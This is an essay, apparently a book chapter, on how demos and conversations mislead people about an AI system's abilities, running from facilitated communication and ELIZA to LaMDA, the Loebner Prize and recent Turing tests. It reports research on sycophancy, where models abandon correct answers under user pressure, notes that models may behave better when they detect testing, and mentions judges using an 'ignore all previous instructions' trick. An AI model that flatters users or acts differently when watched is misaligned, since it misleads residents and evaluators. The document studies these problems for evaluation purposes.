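Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. *Whose Voice Is It, Anyway?* (Viadero, 1994) reports that at least 22 such cases had come to public attention by January 1994. In one, officials in New York tried to remove a 14-year-old girl from her father's custody. Messages typed with another facilitator also accused the girl's two grandfathers, who had both been dead for years. A judge refused to admit the messages as evidence, and the case collapsed after ten months. Nationwide, six accusations led to convictions or guilty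 pleas, but most accusations did not hold up in court.

Staff at the O. D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State used the method themselves and expected a test to support it. They chose the 12 residents who seemed best at it and nine committed facilitators. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a critic's account of the 1993 study, describes the design. Residents had to name pictures of everyday objects, and a screen let the researchers control what each person saw:

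- The resident saw a picture that the facilitator could not see, and typed with the facilitator's help.
- The resident saw a picture and typed without physical help.
- Both saw a picture, which was sometimes the same one and sometimes different.

In 180 trials, the judges found no clear case of a resident naming a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the two saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture, according to the study's abstract, which SUNY Cortland reproduces. This was much more informative than a plain failure, because test nerves might stop someone from naming a cup but would not make them type the name of a picture only the facilitator could see.

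The result devastated the facilitators, who had not known that they were doing the typing. In a later paper, *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students still got 82% of easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, right, compared with 54% of hard ones. They also underestimated how often they had been correct. Knowledge can evidently affect what people do even when they are trying not to use it, which may help explain how the facilitators typed answers without realizing it.

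Supporters objected that tests were stressful, that people with autism can struggle to find a specific word, and that they need to trust their facilitator. Later studies tried to address these objections. In one, 21 people received 20 hours of training with the method, and none showed unexpected abilities when their facilitators could not see or hear the questions. In *Authorship in facilitated communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested all 11 users in two Finnish schools. A speech therapist the users already knew ran the sessions, and the researchers accepted approximate descriptions as correct. The method did not work for any of the users, although school staff had judged six of the children to be of normal or superior intelligence from their facilitated writing.

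The evidence varies somewhat. Viadero cites a count of 38 studies in which 11 of 304 participants showed signs of communicating. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both users' and facilitators' styles in facilitated writing, but its method cannot show who supplied the content. Saloviita and colleagues found that, from 1999 onwards, every study that controlled what the facilitator knew counted against facilitated communication, while those based on uncontrolled observation were all presented as supporting it.

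### What carries over to language models

A user can put the answer in the question, even if the chatbot receives only text and can't see anyone's head move. Suppose an official asks the city's chatbot, "Her brother buys and cooks his own food, so his wages don't count, do they?" The question includes both the fact that decides the case and the conclusion, and a resident might mention neither.

Follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" can also be cues if the official asks them only after a mistake, much like Jaime Teevan's objection to GPT-4's sentence. Hans could nearly always correct an error when someone asked him how many units he was off by. An official who rephrases a question until the system answers correctly is also ending the test at the right answer, just as a movement of von Osten's head ended Hans's tapping at the right number.

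Language models respond strongly to what users seem to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Many researchers test it by pushing a model away from a correct answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) selects multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered, then adds a user's wrong opinion and counts how many answers flip. In all three models tested, repeated pressure over several rounds flipped more answers than a single statement did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models changed from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

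In a demo, the pressure is often toward the right answer. An expert who knows that answer may nudge the model into correcting a mistake, which makes the model look competent to the audience. The same model could follow a resident's misunderstanding just as readily.

The effect also appears when no single answer is correct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent verdicts on personal disputes with their replies to the person involved. GPT-5 shifted from blaming the user to clearing them at a rate of 40.6%, and the other way at a rate of 3.5%. For Claude the rates were 27.7% and zero. Wording seems to matter too. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed more with statements than with questions, and more still when the user wrote in the first person.

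Models do not always go along with the user. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), three older models, including GPT-4o mini, increasingly took neutral positions on debatable topics instead of agreeing. A common explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models already show the tendency before that training, and attributes part of the conflict to how studies measure it. A buyer therefore needs test results for the particular system in the kind of conversation its users will have.

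Unlike Hans, who could not do arithmetic at all, today's models solve problems whose answers the user does not know, including mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. A user's cues cannot supply those answers, so it would be wrong to dismiss language models in general as Clever Hans. It is still useful to ask whether a particular success came from the model's own ability to work out the answer or from the questioner, a copy of the question in the training data or a search tool. A model may also behave unusually well because it has detected that it is being tested.

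Pfungst removed one possible source of Hans's answers at a time and checked whether the horse could still answer correctly. The city could do the same with 100 benefit cases that its caseworkers have already settled. People who don't know the answers would type in the cases without follow-up questions, and someone else would score the replies. The city could then repeat each case with a correct suggestion from the user, and again with a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot gets 80 cases right without a suggestion, 95 with a correct one and 60 with a wrong one. An official who knows the rules and whose questions hint at the right answers would see accuracy close to 95%, while residents who have misunderstood the rules would get 60%.

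A chatbot needs to resist wrong suggestions but still accept valid corrections. One that never changed its answer would do well against wrong suggestions but would be useless to a resident who had mistyped her income and wanted to correct it. SycoBench-600, a test that *FIGS* (2026) describes, varies the user's doubt, claimed authority and wrong suggestions, and also measures how selectively a model accepts corrections. Most of its items involve only one exchange, so it provides little evidence about pressure that builds over a long conversation.

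## ELIZA and later reports of single conversations

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and people still reprint one of its conversations as the classic chatbot demo. People who typed messages to ELIZA supplied most of the meaning in its replies, much as von Osten and his visitors had unknowingly given Hans his answers sixty years earlier.

ELIZA needed a script, a separate list of rules for one kind of conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

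### How DOCTOR produced a reply

In the famous conversation, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum printed the whole script as an appendix, so anyone can trace the steps:

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right, looking for keywords. It reaches the comma without finding one, so it deletes "Well".
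2. "My" is a keyword. The program changes it to "your" and also changes "me" to "you".
3. Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. The first pattern for "my" requires a family word, such as "mother" or "brother". "Boyfriend" is not on the list, so this pattern fails.
4. The second pattern fits any sentence containing "your". It separates whatever comes before "your" (here nothing), the word itself, and "boyfriend made you come here".
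5. A reassembly rule builds the reply from these parts. The first rule for this pattern puts "your" in front of the last part. The next time the pattern fits, the program uses the next rule, which keeps it from repeating itself.

ELIZA would apply the same steps to "My toaster made me come here" and reply "Your toaster made you come here", and even that reply might seem patient if it came from a therapist.

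The program's last line is more impressive because it looks like a therapist's insight. After the woman says that her father is afraid of everybody, the program asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. She types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. Whenever "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, the program saved a reworded copy to use when a later input contained no keyword. "Bullies" contained none, so the program used the oldest copy it had saved, which was the sentence about the boyfriend.

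Each of ELIZA's other replies responded only to the sentence just before it. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, therefore calls any other continuity that readers noticed "entirely illusionary". He told new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse.

He also suggested testing a program's understanding by whether it could draw valid conclusions from what people told it, which is a better test than whether it could keep a conversation going. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, the program should infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this, but current language models do it easily. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, wrote that language models were essentially as lost as ELIZA when a user refers back to something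 earlier in a conversation. That was harsh in 2024 and is clearly wrong about the best models now.

### The secretary and the printed conversation

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In 1967 he presented this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. He went further in a 1976 book, concluding that even a very brief encounter with a fairly simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

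The story only weakly supports that conclusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't believe the diary understands them. She may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

The tendency Weizenbaum worried about, now called the ELIZA effect, is real, though "delusional" may be the wrong word for it. Shrager argues that people who talk to a program interpret it the way they normally interpret everything else, and that this usually works well.

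Later writers have often assumed that the secretary was also the woman in the printed conversation. The Eliza Archaeology project could not confirm this, and its researchers have discussed whether the woman was fictional or a composite of several users. They also found different versions of the conversation. In one dated 22 March 1965, the woman types "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with "father". In the 1966 article she types "It's true. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with "my mother".

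Small edits like these could change the program's reply. Under the published rules, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother" produces "Tell me more about your family". Without "my", the family rule would not apply, and the reply would be "You don't seem quite certain".

The program's side of the conversation seems largely genuine. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got an early version of the code running again in December 2024, after a colleague found a printout in Weizenbaum's papers. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the conversation except in two places. The researchers had to change "I'm depressed" to "I am depressed", because the contraction produced gibberish and could crash the program a few turns later. One reply also came out as "= DIT".

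The recovered code lacks some functions that the 1966 article describes, so the published version may not have had these faults. But the early program also crashed on inputs containing numbers, such as "you are 999 today", and readers of the famous conversation could not have guessed that. The archive also held many unpublished conversations, and Weizenbaum had edited a lot of them by hand. The conversation the public knows is therefore a demo that he selected and tidied, although Time's *POP-PSYCH, or, Doc, I'm Fed Up with These Boring Figures* presented excerpts as "an actual dialogue" with a distraught young lady.

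The same conversation has also led people to underestimate ELIZA. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), summarising their book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), count at least five major versions, and other scripts for uses such as psychiatric research and teaching mathematics. Later versions could run several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used them. Anyone who knew only the therapist script would have missed most of what the system could do.

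### A proposal for crowded hospitals

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum for a while, wanted to treat patients with a program like ELIZA. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed that such a program could serve mental hospitals with too few therapists. An article on the website of eMHIC, a digital mental health network, quotes their claim that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system".

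The original proposal was more cautious than that sentence suggests. Colby and colleagues wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use, and proposed using it in hospitals only if the method proved beneficial. They expected human therapists to help design and run the system rather than be replaced by it.

*An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) cites the 1966 paper as finding that almost everyone who had used Colby's programs felt annoyed or frustrated. The computer often failed to answer pertinent questions.

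In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) recalls the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov trying Colby's program at Stanford in 1965. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and the program asked about his family. He then confided his worries about his wife and children while other people watched. For McCorduck, this single demo turned AI from an amusing abstraction into "something deeper and richer".

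Colby argued that patients in state hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a program they could use at any time would be better than nothing. Bill Gates made a similar argument about AI medical advice in parts of Africa. Weizenbaum thought a machine should not do this work at all. Datamuseum.dk, a Danish computing history site, quotes his view that a helper must "participate in the other's experience of those problems" and understand them through empathy.

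Weizenbaum's objection was about what therapy is, so better results for patients would not have answered it. A trial could have tested Colby's claim, though, and might have found it false, since a program that frustrates a depressed patient could be worse than no program. Without a comparison group, no number of conversations like Yershov's could have settled whether Colby was right.

ELIZA never had a clinical test, but Selmi and colleagues planned a clinical trial of a different program, which used mostly multiple-choice questions. They would randomly assign volunteers with mild to moderate depression to the computer, to a human therapist, or to supportive help on request.

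### Two verdicts from June 2022

In June 2022, two well-known judgments about language models appeared within days of each other, one based too heavily on impressive answers and the other on bad ones.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing whether the company's chatbot model LaMDA produced hateful language. After months of conversations, he concluded that it was sentient and published an interview with it as evidence. In the interview, he plainly cues LaMDA with a question that contains the answer. He says he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if this is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and calls itself a person.

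Nitasha Tiku, a reporter for the Washington Post, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. The reply was that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine objected that LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear, but that would explain the answers in his own interview equally well. He disclosed that he and a collaborator had joined several sessions into one for that interview and reworded some of their own questions, though not LaMDA's replies.

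Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The interview is very weak evidence that LaMDA had feelings, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can talk about loneliness and fear whether or not it feels anything.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had warned about the ELIZA effect for years, made the opposite mistake in The Economist. He and a colleague, David Bender, had put nonsense questions to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. It also gave them a world record time for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

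*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, tried such questions again with a different prompt, which told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense. GPT-3 did so. It could evidently recognise nonsense, but Hofstadter's prompts had not led it to say so. GPT-3 worked by continuing a text, and a confident answer is a likely continuation after a question if nothing suggests that the question might be a joke.

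The new prompt also warned the model to expect nonsense, which ordinary users would not do. The reply was therefore better evidence of what GPT-3 could do, while Hofstadter's questions were better evidence of how it would behave in use. A fair test would also include sensible questions, because a model could catch all the nonsense by answering "yo be real" to everything.

Poor prompting makes a bad demo less informative than it seems. In the earlier illustration, a bad demo lowered the city's estimated probability that its chatbot was fit from 50% to about 14%, because fit systems rarely gave bad demos. If clumsy prompts made 20% of fit systems and 40% of unfit ones look bad, the estimate should fall only to about 33%. An official who gets a poor answer to a vague question should try a more detailed one before giving up on the system. The official should record both results, because many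 residents will ask vague questions too.

Neither episode shows how current models behave. Today's leading chatbots normally point out, without special prompting, that nobody has moved the Golden Gate Bridge to Egypt. Hofstadter said in 2023 that the progress of such systems had shaken some of his core beliefs. A model is less likely to catch a false premise that sounds reasonable, such as a resident's mistaken belief about whose wages count towards her household's income. Current models can also discuss their own possible feelings more fluently than LaMDA could, but their answers depend heavily on how their developers trained them, so such conversations are still very weak evidence of sentience.

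### The conversations nobody reported

The cases of the secretary, Yershov and Lemoine are good evidence that a conversation with a program can strongly affect people, even those who know it is a program. They do not show how common this is. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or out of how many. If a program captivated three users in a hundred and bored the rest, all the anecdotes would come from those three. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. This suggests that his reaction was unusual, although it is not survey evidence.

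A report of an impression cannot show whether the impression was wrong. ELIZA's rules are public, so anyone can check that it did not understand the woman's troubles. Hofstadter's verdict on GPT-3 looked much weaker once someone had changed the prompt. Nobody has an equally decisive test for sentience, so a similar check could not settle the argument about LaMDA.

Weizenbaum saw early on that ELIZA's effect on people should be studied with experiments. In the 1966 article he suggested making the program systematically worse to find when people stopped believing in it, and asked how much this belief depended on what they had heard about the program beforehand. According to Shrager, he also drafted a detailed outline of such experiments, but he never carried them out.

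## What judges got wrong in the Loebner Prize and later Turing tests

Weizenbaum never ran his experiments, but others have since recorded thousands of judgments about whether a conversation partner was a person or a program. Most come from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the usual version, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and has to say which is which.

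These tests have probably produced the largest collection of short conversations with recorded verdicts that can be checked against the truth. Unlike anecdotes such as the one about Weizenbaum's secretary, they include the people who were not impressed. The judges were not deciding whether a system was fit for use, so their error rates don't measure how often demos mislead buyers. But many of the conversations were about as long as a quick demo, and the records are good evidence of what people ask and notice when they judge a system by talking to it.

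### PARRY and the excuse a persona gives

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who wanted to treat hospital patients with a program like ELIZA, also built PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoia. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* that PARRY searched each message for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent messages, such as "You belong in a hospital", raised its numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which helped determine which prewritten reply it chose.

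Eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then sent 100 other psychiatrists two transcripts, one with PARRY and one with a real patient, and asked which was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question. Both results are about what guessing would produce.

Much of PARRY's success came from its persona. A reader would normally count an incoherent reply against a program, but a psychiatrist who expects paranoia can take it as a symptom. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) includes comments the interviewers made during the interviews. One asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, but suggested that the patient might have become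 too defensive to answer directly. The same psychiatrist had found an earlier evasive reply "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. The interviewers did not yet know that one of their patients might be a program, so they had little reason to look for another explanation.

PARRY also had help from an assistant, who read the psychiatrists' messages and retyped any that contained mistakes, because small typing errors could confuse the program. A buyer would want to know if a salesperson was correcting inputs this way during a demo.

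Colby himself found the best evidence that the test was weak. He made a version of PARRY that ignored what the interviewer typed and picked its sentences at random. When psychiatrists compared its transcripts with those of real patients, 34 of 69 identified the program correctly, which was again about the rate expected from guessing.

He learned much more by asking narrower questions about the transcripts. Psychiatrists who rated each reply on separate scales found PARRY more bizarre than the real patients and worse at understanding language, and they rated the random version worse still. Asking which patient was the program had not revealed these differences.

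Weizenbaum mocked the approach by announcing a model of an autistic patient who never responded, which could run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". Colby and Hilf were more modest about PARRY than the joke suggests, writing that it would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves instead of reading other people's interviews.

### The first Loebner contest

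The New York businessman Hugh Loebner set up the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges did their own questioning. He promised $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted Turing test and a smaller prize each year for the most humanlike entry. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, where Shieber was a referee.

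The organisers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people without special expertise in computer science. At the interviews, applicants tried ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached. According to *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992), more than half of them said they were talking to a human. Seibel bought the contest transcripts from the museum and spoke to some of the participants.

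Each judge was supposed to have about 15 minutes with each of six programs and four people. Computer faults left only two of the people in the contest, and the organisers cut the conversations to about seven minutes to meet press deadlines. The judges ranked the eight terminals from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

No program of the time could have passed as human in open conversation, so the organisers added two rules. Each terminal was limited to one topic, such as dry martinis or Shakespeare, and judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The referees tried to work out what the second rule meant by imagining a chat with a stranger on a plane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" would be acceptable, while "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" would be a trick.

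On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but individual judges mistook programs for humans in eight of 60 judgements, or 13%. Five of the ten judges made this mistake about the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, two about a program by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one about a program that played a seven-year-old.

The programs were not good. Many used ELIZA's method of repeating people's words back to them, and computer experts could easily tell they were programs. When one judge accused Weintraub's program of being difficult and added "aren't you?", it repeated the accusation and ended with "aren't i?"

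Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. Shieber calls this tactic "PARRY's finesse" and thinks Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. At the press conference, Shieber asked him how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber said the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times. The rules forbade that too, so the judges could not have used either method.

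### People taken for computers

Some judges also mistook a person for a program. Researchers call this the confederate effect because contest organisers call the human participants confederates. At least one judge marked Cynthia Clay, a writer who answered questions about Shakespeare, as a computer because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

Shieber counts three judges who made this mistake. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the contest, and Seibel each count two. Ten judges each assessed two people, so the error rate was 15% by Shieber's count and 10% by the other two, close to the 13% for programs.

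The two men also disagreed about what the errors meant. Shieber suspected that the instructions had caused some of them. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human, and after the computer faults exactly two were. A judge who took Clay for a computer therefore had to mark a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have happened in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who had mistaken Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people, so they had not chosen it just to reach two. Shieber attributed those rankings to the program's whimsical persona.

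The instructions probably explain even fewer errors than Epstein or Shieber allowed. Epstein mentions that two judges ignored them and marked only one terminal as human. There were two people, so each of these judges must have mistaken at least one person for a computer. By Epstein's count, no other judge misjudged a person, so the instructions forced no errors about programs. By Shieber's count, they could have forced about one of the eight.

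Epstein concluded that AI had made little progress in 25 years. He was judging a whole field by a few weak demos, a mistake decision makers can also make. Shieber points out that few serious researchers had entered, because tricks were the best way to win a yearly contest and the researchers' own work was unlikely to show up in one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, expected to learn more about people than about AI. Shieber doubted even that, because nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment.

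### Later contests

Weintraub won again in 1992 with much the same approach, on the topic "men vs. women". Education Week reports that several judges mistook a program for a person that year too. The third contest had three programs and five people. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that judges mistook two of the people for programs. Those two were discussing abortion and martial arts, and one judge rated Weintraub's program as more human than both.

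The organisers later dropped the topic limits, but personas kept working. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1998 winner, which posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to ask for rescue. A judge could hardly expect her to be calm or well informed. But de Aenlle (2001) reports in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* that the programs fooled none of the judges in 2001.

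In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges. In an evaluation of the contest, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues criticised some of the judges as well as the programs. Asking whether the other side is a computer, for example, is close to useless, because a person and a well-prepared program will both deny it. In 2010 the winner, Suzette, fooled one of four judges.

The best-known result came from a separate event that the University of Reading organised in London in 2014. After five-minute conversations, 10 of 30 judges thought a program called Eugene Goostman was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in its knowledge and flaws in its English. The organisers announced that the program had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges.

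That threshold comes from Turing's prediction that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer after five minutes. He did not say that a program that managed this could think. By the same standard, Weintraub's program had passed in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges, and Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the test.

For the 2018 contest, the organisers chose the finalists by asking each program the same 20 questions and giving each answer up to two marks. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains all the answers. Tutor came first with 27 of the 40 marks, partly by politely declining to answer. Asked who said "I have a dream", it replied "Sorry, I'm not sure who" and got full marks. Aidan also got two marks, for naming Martin Luther King. Momo got one mark for "I don't know who", which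 differs from Tutor's answer mainly in lacking the apology.

The last two questions needed some reasoning. One described someone going to the toilet during a film "because it was too long" and asked what was too long. Momo was the only program to answer both correctly, and it finished eighth of 11. This scoring may be reasonable in a contest about seeming human, since many people can't name the author of a quotation. But a buyer who used the same marks to choose an information service would have picked the program that was best at excusing its failure to answer.

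### Controlled tests with language models

The contests usually had a dozen judges or fewer, and the rules changed from year to year. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran much larger tests with the same rules for every system. They released the first results in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a study with longer conversations.

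The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. A system that judges could not tell from a person would be chosen in half of its games. The researchers included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak imitation.

Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the AI system as the human.

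| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online judges, 5 minutes | Online judges, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
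| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Over all 1,023 five-minute games, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% of the time without it. Adding a description of a character made the same model go from usually losing to real people to usually beating them. Jones and Bergen had elicited this performance carefully, picking the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, but they then measured its success in new games rather than just reporting their best earlier results.

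They argue that needing a persona does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and a model without any would admit to being an AI. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* quotes Jones as saying that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

The confederate effect is built into this design, because a judge who takes the AI system for the human must also take the real person for a machine. When GPT-4.5 had its persona, judges made this mistake in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The real people had not been told to play a shy 19-year-old, as GPT-4.5 had, and judges might have identified them as human more often if they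 had been.

ELIZA's result is the most useful one for a buyer. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%. This was not a measurable difference, even though GPT-4o could write programs, translate letters and explain a benefit rule, and ELIZA could do none of these things. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

The 15-minute study tested whether judges needed more time. Its 205 judges played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the short games, but still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama 3.1 with the persona. Among online judges, Llama's share of wins was 9 percentage points lower than in the short games and ELIZA's was 11 points lower, so the extra time may have helped a little, but the samples are too small to be sure. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so GPT-5's lower score might reflect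 either the change of model or the longer time limit.

Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate in any of the studies. Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit AI experts, who might have done better.

### Questions that helped and questions that misled

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about topics such as the other side's job or day. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation had gone. Some gave only a feeling that they were right.

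Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick like telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. The Loebner rules had banned such questions because they counted as trickery. Few judges tried these methods, and those who did may simply have been better judges, but the result fits what Weintraub said about his own program in 1991. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because the models had learned from so much human writing on those subjects.

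Accurate judges also looked at how each side handled questions and what it did not know. One correctly picked the human because the person "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a model must therefore hide some of its knowledge. Another judge mistook Cynthia Clay, a human, for a machine because she seemed to know too much.

A study in Finland suggests that judges can do worse than chance when they rely on the wrong clue. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to have trouble passing for a Finn, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They let the model write its own persona. Thirty-six judges compared its answers with a real person's, one question at a time, with no time limit.

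The judges made 178 assessments of single answers. They were right in 66, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The final verdicts alone are too few to rule out that Finnish judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong. But the assessments of single answers also suggest that the judges did no better than chance, and the differences between methods are more informative than the total.

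The researchers grouped the assessments by the judge's main reason, then scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong assessments from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total. Guessing would give a score near 0.

| Main reason for the verdict | Assessments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known or supposed habits of AI systems | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
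| Physical surroundings and situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Only the score for style clearly differed from chance, and it was below chance. Half of the judges began with style. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments and were right in two. One judge asked what advice each side would give its ten-year-old self. The first answer casually suggested not worrying so much about other people, and the second included starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb, but the model had written it.

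Sorting reasons this way takes some judgement, and the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the cases. The finding about colloquial language is more solid because the judges named that clue themselves. In earlier games, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the best clue. Segersven and Henttonen think the Finnish judges went wrong because they had an outdated idea of what models could write.

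Expertise in the subject may help judges more than general familiarity with AI. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers knew from experience what a real answer would contain. An official who has handled benefit claims for years has a similar advantage when testing the city's chatbot, at least if they ask about difficult claims rather than just chat.

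### What carries over to a demo

City officials know that the benefits chatbot is a machine, so they are unlikely to repeat the judges' exact mistake. But an official who chats with it is likely to look at some of the same things, such as whether it sounds natural, answers smoothly and seems pleasant. The vendor can change all of these with a few lines of instructions, without giving the chatbot any more information about benefits.

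Seeming human can conflict with doing the job well. Judges rewarded slang, vagueness and ignorance, but a resident needs the correct deadline in plain words, from a system with more knowledge of the rules than most people have. Judges in a Turing test would recognize a chatbot that was excellent at explaining benefits as a machine almost at once. The result of such a test is therefore no reason to buy or reject a system.

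The city could test how much tone sways its own officials by having them rate answers to the same 20 questions from two versions of the chatbot, one warm and one plain, with the same facts in both. If the officials rated the warm version as more accurate, its tone would be affecting their ratings. They would probably judge better if they gave separate scores for each thing that matters, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it leaves out a document the resident needs. Colby's psychiatrists similarly noticed more when they used separate scales.

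The officials could also rate a deliberately bad chatbot alongside the vendor's, without knowing which is which. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA this way, and Colby's random version of PARRY served the same purpose. If the officials can't tell the bad chatbot from the vendor's, the city should not rely on their good opinion of either.

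## Experiments on how people infer ability from answers

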